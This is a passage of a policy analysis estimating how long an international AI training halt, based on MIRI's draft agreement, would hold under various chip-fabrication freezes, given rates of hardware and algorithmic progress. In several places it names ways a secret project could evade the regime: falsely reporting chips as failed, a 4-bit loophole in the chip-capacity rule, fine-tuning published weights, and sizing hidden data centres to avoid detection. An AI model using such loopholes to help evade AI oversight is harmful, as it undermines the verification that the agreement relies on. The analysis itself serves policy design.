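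A shrinking global stock of chips would not by itself make a secret training run much harder, because the run needs only a tiny share of that stock. Chip failures could even help hide one. If a country owned a million H100s and falsely reported that 10% had failed, it could divert 100,000, enough for a frontier training run. Scher and colleagues address this by treating broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, and by banning the salvage of parts without permission.

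### Residual rates by type of freeze

Under a leading-edge shutdown, new chips would at first deliver less compute per dollar than today's best. They would start at 0.96 times today's level for 7 nm chips at market prices, 0.74 for 16 nm chips at market prices with the data centre included, and 0.45 for the same 16 nm chips at production cost. AI chips could no longer move to a better node, so the central ceiling on improvement falls from 4× to 3.3× and the high one from 20× to 13×. In the central case, new chips would regain today's level a little over two years after the redesigned versions arrived. In the low case they never would, because a 1.4× improvement from 0.45 reaches only 0.63.

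MIRI's draft would also restrict better designs. The remaining gains would come from 4-bit training on chips that already support it, better packaging yields, and perhaps existing designs for better nodes. Ceilings of 1×, 1.4× and 3×, with a τ of five years, are reasonable guesses for what officials might permit.

Under a coalition freeze, the rate depends on the best-value chips available anywhere. Huawei's newest chip offers about 0.44 times the B300's 8-bit speed per dollar. If that grew 10% a year, it would reach 1.15 times today's best after ten years, less than members would achieve in the central case under either rule. The high estimate assumes that China develops EUV machines and sustains growth of 35% a year, which would take its chips to 8.9 times today's best over the same ten years. That is unlikely, since Chinese production with EUV machines probably won't begin before 2030.

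The table gives average yearly growth in compute per dollar over the first ten years, including any initial drop but excluding changes in profit margins and scarcity.

| Freeze | Starting level (today's best = 1) | Low | Central | High | Central level after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 1 | 30% | 35% | 40% | 20 |
| (a) Node freeze, design unrestricted | 1 | 3% | 10% | 21% | 2.7 |
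| (a) Node freeze with design restricted, as in MIRI's draft | 1 | 0% | 3% | 10% | 1.3 |
| (b) Leading-edge shutdown | 0.45–0.96 | −5% | 6% | 17% | 1.7 |
| (c) Coalition node freeze, China outside | 1 | 3% | 10% | 24% | 2.7 |
| (c) Coalition shutdown, China outside | 0.45–0.96 | −5% | 6% | 24% | 1.7 |

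## From the residual rate to how long a halt holds

Slowing hardware progress makes a halt last longer, but the same slowdown can add one year or fifty. Most of the difference depends on how quickly researchers learn to train an equally capable AI with less computing power. The added time also depends on how much computing power dangerous AI needs and how much a secret project can obtain.

### The limits in MIRI's draft

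MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, sets its training limits in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations a run performs. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The draft would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train existing models. Owners of any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to register it and keep it in a monitored facility.

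The limit on chips is meant to keep unregistered owners from reaching the limit on training. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second (16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5), so they need about a week for 10²² operations, 73 days for 10²³ and two years for 10²⁴. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* points out that a two-year run would be longer than any before it and that somebody might notice it.

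Better hardware doesn't change these limits. If compute per dollar rose tenfold, a run of 10²⁴ operations would still be illegal, and a cluster with the capacity of 16 H100s would still need two years to finish it. But the run would use less power and space, and its cost would fall from around a million dollars today, by MIRI's estimate, to about $100,000. A project willing to break the chip limit could build a cluster with ten times the capacity for the same money.

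Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability. A run could therefore become dangerous while staying below the legal limit.

Hardware improvements generally do not affect the limits, but number formats are a partial exception. The draft measures a chip's capacity as its speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes, so seven B200s count as slightly less than 16 H100s. But the seven B200s perform twice as many operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic as the 16 H100s do in 8-bit, and at half of peak speed they would reach 10²⁴ operations in one year. Officials could close this loophole by changing the definition of capacity.

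### A formula for the holding time

Suppose a secret project has a fixed budget. We can define the gap as the number of operations dangerous AI would take with today's algorithms, divided by the number the project can afford today. If dangerous AI took 10²⁷ operations and the project could afford 10²⁴, the gap would be 1,000.

Each year, better hardware multiplies the operations the budget buys by a factor h, and better algorithms divide the operations needed by a factor a. The project reaches dangerous AI when these improvements, multiplied together, equal the gap:

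years = ln(gap) / (ln h + ln a)

For a gap of 1,000, the formula gives:

| | Hardware improves 40% a year (h = 1.4) | Hardware does not improve (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve threefold a year (a = 3) | 4.8 years | 6.3 years |
| Algorithms improve 10% a year (a = 1.1) | 16 years | 72 years |

Stopping hardware progress adds a year and a half in the first row and 56 years in the second. Hardware supplies less than a quarter of total progress (0.34 out of 1.44 in logarithms) when algorithms improve threefold a year, but almost four-fifths when they improve by 10% a year.

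One-off hardware gains also shorten the halt more when algorithms improve slowly. With no other hardware progress, a single tenfold gain shortens it by ln(10) / ln(a) years, which is about two years at a = 3 and about 24 years at a = 1.1.

The same calculation works with the residual rates for each type of freeze, except that h is not constant, because gains under a freeze gradually run out. The next table uses the central curve for each freeze and 35% annual growth where there is no freeze. The shutdown begins at 0.74 of today's compute per dollar.

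| Years to close a gap of 1,000 | a = 20 | a = 3 | a = 1.5 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 2.1 | 4.9 | 10 | 17 |
| Node freeze, design unrestricted | 2.2 | 5.6 | 14 | 58 |
| Node freeze, design restricted | 2.3 | 6.1 | 16 | 69 |
| Leading-edge shutdown | 2.3 | 6.0 | 15 | 63 |
| No hardware improvement | 2.3 | 6.3 | 17 | 72 |

The central figures are the same for a freeze by a coalition that does not include China. Even the strictest freeze adds little more than a year to the holding time at a = 3, but a node freeze more than triples it at a = 1.1.

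Errors in the residual rate also matter much more when a is close to 1. Using the low or high curve for a node freeze instead of the central one gives a range of 5.2 to 6.1 years at a = 3, but 42 to 69 years at a = 1.1. The length of a very long halt also depends on whether design gains run out. If compute per dollar kept growing 10% a year indefinitely, the 58 years in the table would shrink to 36.

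### Nobody knows the gap

A gap of 1,000 is only an illustration. MIRI says nobody knows how many operations it would take to train superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. Developers can predict from small runs how well a larger model will predict text, but they can't infer from this what the model will be able to do. The predictions also assume fixed algorithms and data, but both are improving quickly.

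MIRI therefore set its ban a little below the compute of some near-frontier models from 2025. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. MIRI doesn't consider these models dangerous in the relevant sense, but it wants a margin for error.

There is somewhat better information about the other half of the gap, the computing that a secret project could obtain. Scher and colleagues judge how hard it would be to find data centres of different sizes. Assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, their judgements translate into the following amounts of hidden training:

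| Size in H100-equivalents | Difficulty of finding it | Operations in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 | Below this size, possibly quite difficult | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 16 | Registration not required | 5 × 10²³ |

If dangerous AI took 10²⁷ operations, a project with 1,000 hidden chips would face a gap of 32, and one with 100 chips a gap of 320. Under a node freeze with a = 3, they would close those gaps in about three and five years. With a = 1.1, they would need 23 and 46 years. A state that can hide a large site would therefore wait much less time than a private group, whatever happens to hardware.

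Existing models could narrow the gap further. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, many of which have published weights. A secret project could start from one of those published models and skip most of the initial training. The limit of 10²³ operations on further training is meant to prevent this, but 16 unregistered H100s would reach it in 73 days.

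Delay in adopting the agreement has a similar effect. In 2025, MIRI imagined that the agreement would take effect one or two years later. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ operations after a two-year delay can achieve as much as a run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations could have at the start. If they improve twentyfold a year, the equivalent is 4 × 10²⁶ operations.

### How fast algorithms improve

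Scher and colleagues use a figure of threefold a year, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The study covers models from 2012 to 2023 and measures only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data.

Scher and colleagues use this figure to argue that a halt has to restrict research. If the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold each year, inspectors have to monitor clusters a third as large each year to keep the same protection. A limit of 16 H100s would become a limit of one H100 after two and a half years, and of a fifteenth of an H100 after five. Eventually, ordinary consumer computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. They conclude that any verification regime that isn't draconian "would only be able to survive a few years".

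Their second argument is that progress can come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. At a threefold improvement per year, that is nearly two years of progress at once. If a research ban had reduced a to 1.1, one secret discovery of that size would shorten the holding time by about 21 years. A successful ban would therefore make the halt last longer but also make it more vulnerable to a single breakthrough.

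Scher and colleagues think a research ban is enforceable partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could also check medium-sized training runs for methods discovered after the halt began. However, we have no historical example for estimating *a* under such a ban. The value of 1.1 is for a ban that works very well.

Several other estimates are close to threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critical discussion revised in February 2026, lists a fourfold guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a threefold estimate by Gundlach and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* uses a median of three with a range of two to six, alongside hardware growth of 35% a year (25% to 47%). Together, the median rates would close a 1,000-fold gap in 4.9 years. It would take 7.5 years with both rates at their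 low ends and 3.2 years with both at their high ends.

Epoch AI uses these rates to work out how long a training run can sensibly last. A developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms, so beyond a certain length it is better to start later and run for less time. Epoch's median answer is 8.6 months, and a simple rule gives the same number:

longest worthwhile run = 1 / (ln h + ln a) years

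When hardware and algorithms each improve by only 10% a year, the rule gives 5.2 years. This weakens one of the safeguards in MIRI's draft. A two-year training run is discouraging while hardware and algorithms are improving quickly, but in a successful halt a patient project would have little reason to wait for better ones before starting. Sixteen H100s could perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 5.2 years, if they kept working that long.

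#### Catching up with existing models

More recent data suggest that a can be much higher than three. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which MIRI published in December 2025, combines Epoch's estimates of training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each capability level, it tracks over time the least compute that had produced a model at that level. The median fall across levels was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was 57-fold, rounded up to 60 in the title. The paper forecasts a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

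The compute needed fell about twofold a year at one level of capability and about 30,000-fold a year at another. Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thinks this spread suggests that the method is unreliable. He first suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result, but withdrew the claim after a rerun without them still gave 16-fold and 44-fold. He also notes that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, and that reasoning models do more of their computing after training. Both make the fall in training compute look larger than it should. Still, he agrees that threefold a year is too low for this kind of progress, and his own forecast for one level of capability implied a fall of about 13-fold in a year.

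These figures measure how quickly developers catch up with a capability that someone else has already reached. Catching up is easier than getting there first, because the leading model can generate training data for smaller ones and competitors know that the goal is possible. If a halt begins before anyone has trained dangerous AI, a secret project has no such model to copy, and the 20-fold rate is probably too high. If a halt begins afterwards, and the model's weights or outputs have spread, a rate like that could be about right. At that rate, the table above gives barely more than two years under any freeze.

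All these estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more. It also says that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Estimates based on past models can also be too low if the developers with the best algorithms tend to use the most compute, and too high if they tend to use less.

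Epoch also suspects that most of the improvement may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. That would make a research ban harder to design, since collecting good data looks less like AI research than inventing a new architecture does. MIRI says its draft would limit improvements in data only "to some extent".

### When better algorithms need more compute

The formula treats h and a as independent. If researchers need more compute to find better algorithms, or if those algorithms work well only in large training runs, then a freeze on hardware also lowers a, and the calculations above understate the freeze's effect.

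*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most past gains in training efficiency to a handful of algorithms that help more in larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* summarises the paper's experiments, which compare the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network. A transformer trained with 10¹⁵ operations matches an LSTM trained with six times as many. At 10¹⁷ operations, the advantage rises to 28-fold. A later rule for dividing compute between model size and training data makes almost no difference at 10²⁰ operations but improves training efficiency tenfold or more in the largest runs.

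From 2017 to 2025, algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient, a factor of 3.5 a year, when the growth in the size of training runs is counted. With runs held at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain is 155-fold, or a factor of 1.9 a year, and most of it comes from the switch to transformers. Forethought argues that this weakens MIRI's case for banning research, because a hard cap on training runs would by itself hold for longer than the threefold figure implies.

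The argument is reasonable, but there are several reasons not to rely too heavily on the 1.9. It applies to runs a million times smaller than MIRI's limit, and a different size would give a different rate. It also measures how well models predict text, while much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, but finds no conclusive evidence. Finally, secret projects could use everything that developers had learned from their largest runs before the halt.

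Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, similarly expects hardware limits to slow algorithmic progress without stopping it. Josephson tested individual techniques on a small language model with 165 million parameters. Three techniques that help at any model size together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Techniques that need large models, above all the transformer, can cut it by a factor of 10 to 50.

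Tom Davidson, who studies the possibility of very rapid AI progress, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He points out that algorithms kept improving even as fewer organisations could afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. If so, MIRI's limit of 16 would hinder much of this research unless scientists did it in monitored facilities.

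DeepSeek's record shows how much progress is possible with limited hardware. According to Josephson, the final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours on export-restricted H800s, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 31 million on H100s. DeepSeek had fewer good chips and partly made up for this with better algorithms. But its most effective techniques work best in large models, and it still had thousands of chips to test them on.

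The next table shows how much the choice of estimate matters for a gap of 1,000 under a node freeze.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly factor a | Holding time |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, runs fixed at 10¹⁸ operations | 1.9 | 9.4 years |
| Ho and colleagues, pre-training to 2023 | 3 | 5.6 years |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, with growing runs | 3.5 | 5.0 years |
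| Amodei's guess in 2025 | 4 | 4.6 years |
| MIRI's forecast for catching up | 20 (2 to 200) | 2.2 years (8.6 to 1.3) |

### Stopping compute growth in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model that explicitly connects compute and algorithms. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two of the milestones the model predicts: an "Automated Coder", which can do all the coding at an AI company, and superintelligence.

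A 2026 calculation runs the model with the settings preferred by Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the project. With no intervention, in the model, an Automated Coder arrives in 2030 and superintelligence follows 1.33 years later. If the compute available for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, the Automated Coder takes about 12 years instead of three, arriving in 2039, and superintelligence takes more than five years after that.

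If growth stops two years later, at the start of 2029, the Automated Coder arrives in March 2031, a delay of only about a year. The delay is short because existing chips keep running, and by 2029 developers would have far more of them, along with better algorithms, and would need little more to build the Automated Coder. The later stop still stretches the period between the two milestones to about four years.

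The model's treatment of research explains most of this. Its developers estimate, partly from interviews and surveys, that ten times as much experiment compute makes research 2.5 times as productive. A hundred times as many people makes it perhaps three times as productive. In their forecasts, experiment compute grows by a factor of 2 to 3 a year and the workforce by a factor of 1.5 to 2, so compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort.

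Without that growth, algorithmic progress eventually slows to around 30% of its normal rate. The slowdown is gradual because the first year of missing chips makes little difference to the total. Over about 12 years, algorithmic progress averages roughly half its normal rate. Larger training runs would have directly contributed about half of overall progress. Losing that half and halving the rate of the rest leaves overall progress at about a quarter of its normal rate.

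If algorithms normally improve threefold a year, half speed means they improve by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, a year. With no hardware improvement, a 1,000-fold gap then takes 12.6 years to close instead of 6.3. At 30% of normal speed, it takes 21 years. A freeze that stopped the growth of research compute would therefore hold much longer than the simple formula implies, even without a research ban.

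The dates in this calculation are out of date because the AI Futures Project later moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. It also changed the model so that developers must train a new AI before they benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast progress less likely. An earlier Automated Coder would leave less time for a stop in 2027 to take effect, so the delay might be closer to the one-year result than the nine-year one.

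Some readers of the calculation doubted that a stop would gain much time. One expected algorithms to improve until a single machine could do what now takes a data centre, and thought the world already had enough chips for an AI with superhuman abilities in most areas. This reader guessed that ending all processor production would multiply the remaining time by 1.3 to 3, adding no more than a few years. The guess isn't based on a model, but its range includes the result for a stop in 2029. Another objection was that researchers who can no longer rely on larger clusters would put more effort into algorithms.

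A reply to the first objection was that a single data centre might be enough to run a known recipe for superintelligence, but finding the recipe could require experience with ever larger models. Davidson and Josephson disagree on the same point, and the existing experiments are too small to settle it.

The calculation also assumes that compute stops growing completely, which a freeze on fabrication would not achieve by itself. Improvements in compute per dollar would account for only a small part of the remaining growth. If spending stayed constant and compute per dollar rose 10% a year, this would increase research effort in the model by about 4% a year, compared with 30% to 55% at normal rates of compute growth.

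Continued chip production matters much more. Sales of AI computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year, mainly because buyers are spending more. If a node freeze cut growth in compute per dollar from 49% to 10% and spending kept rising at the same pace, sales would still grow about 1.8-fold a year. By the model's estimates, this would preserve roughly two-thirds of the growth in research effort that comes from compute. To get close to the nine-year delay, a halt would also need a cap on the number of chips, such as the one MIRI's draft permits, or strict limits on using them for AI research.
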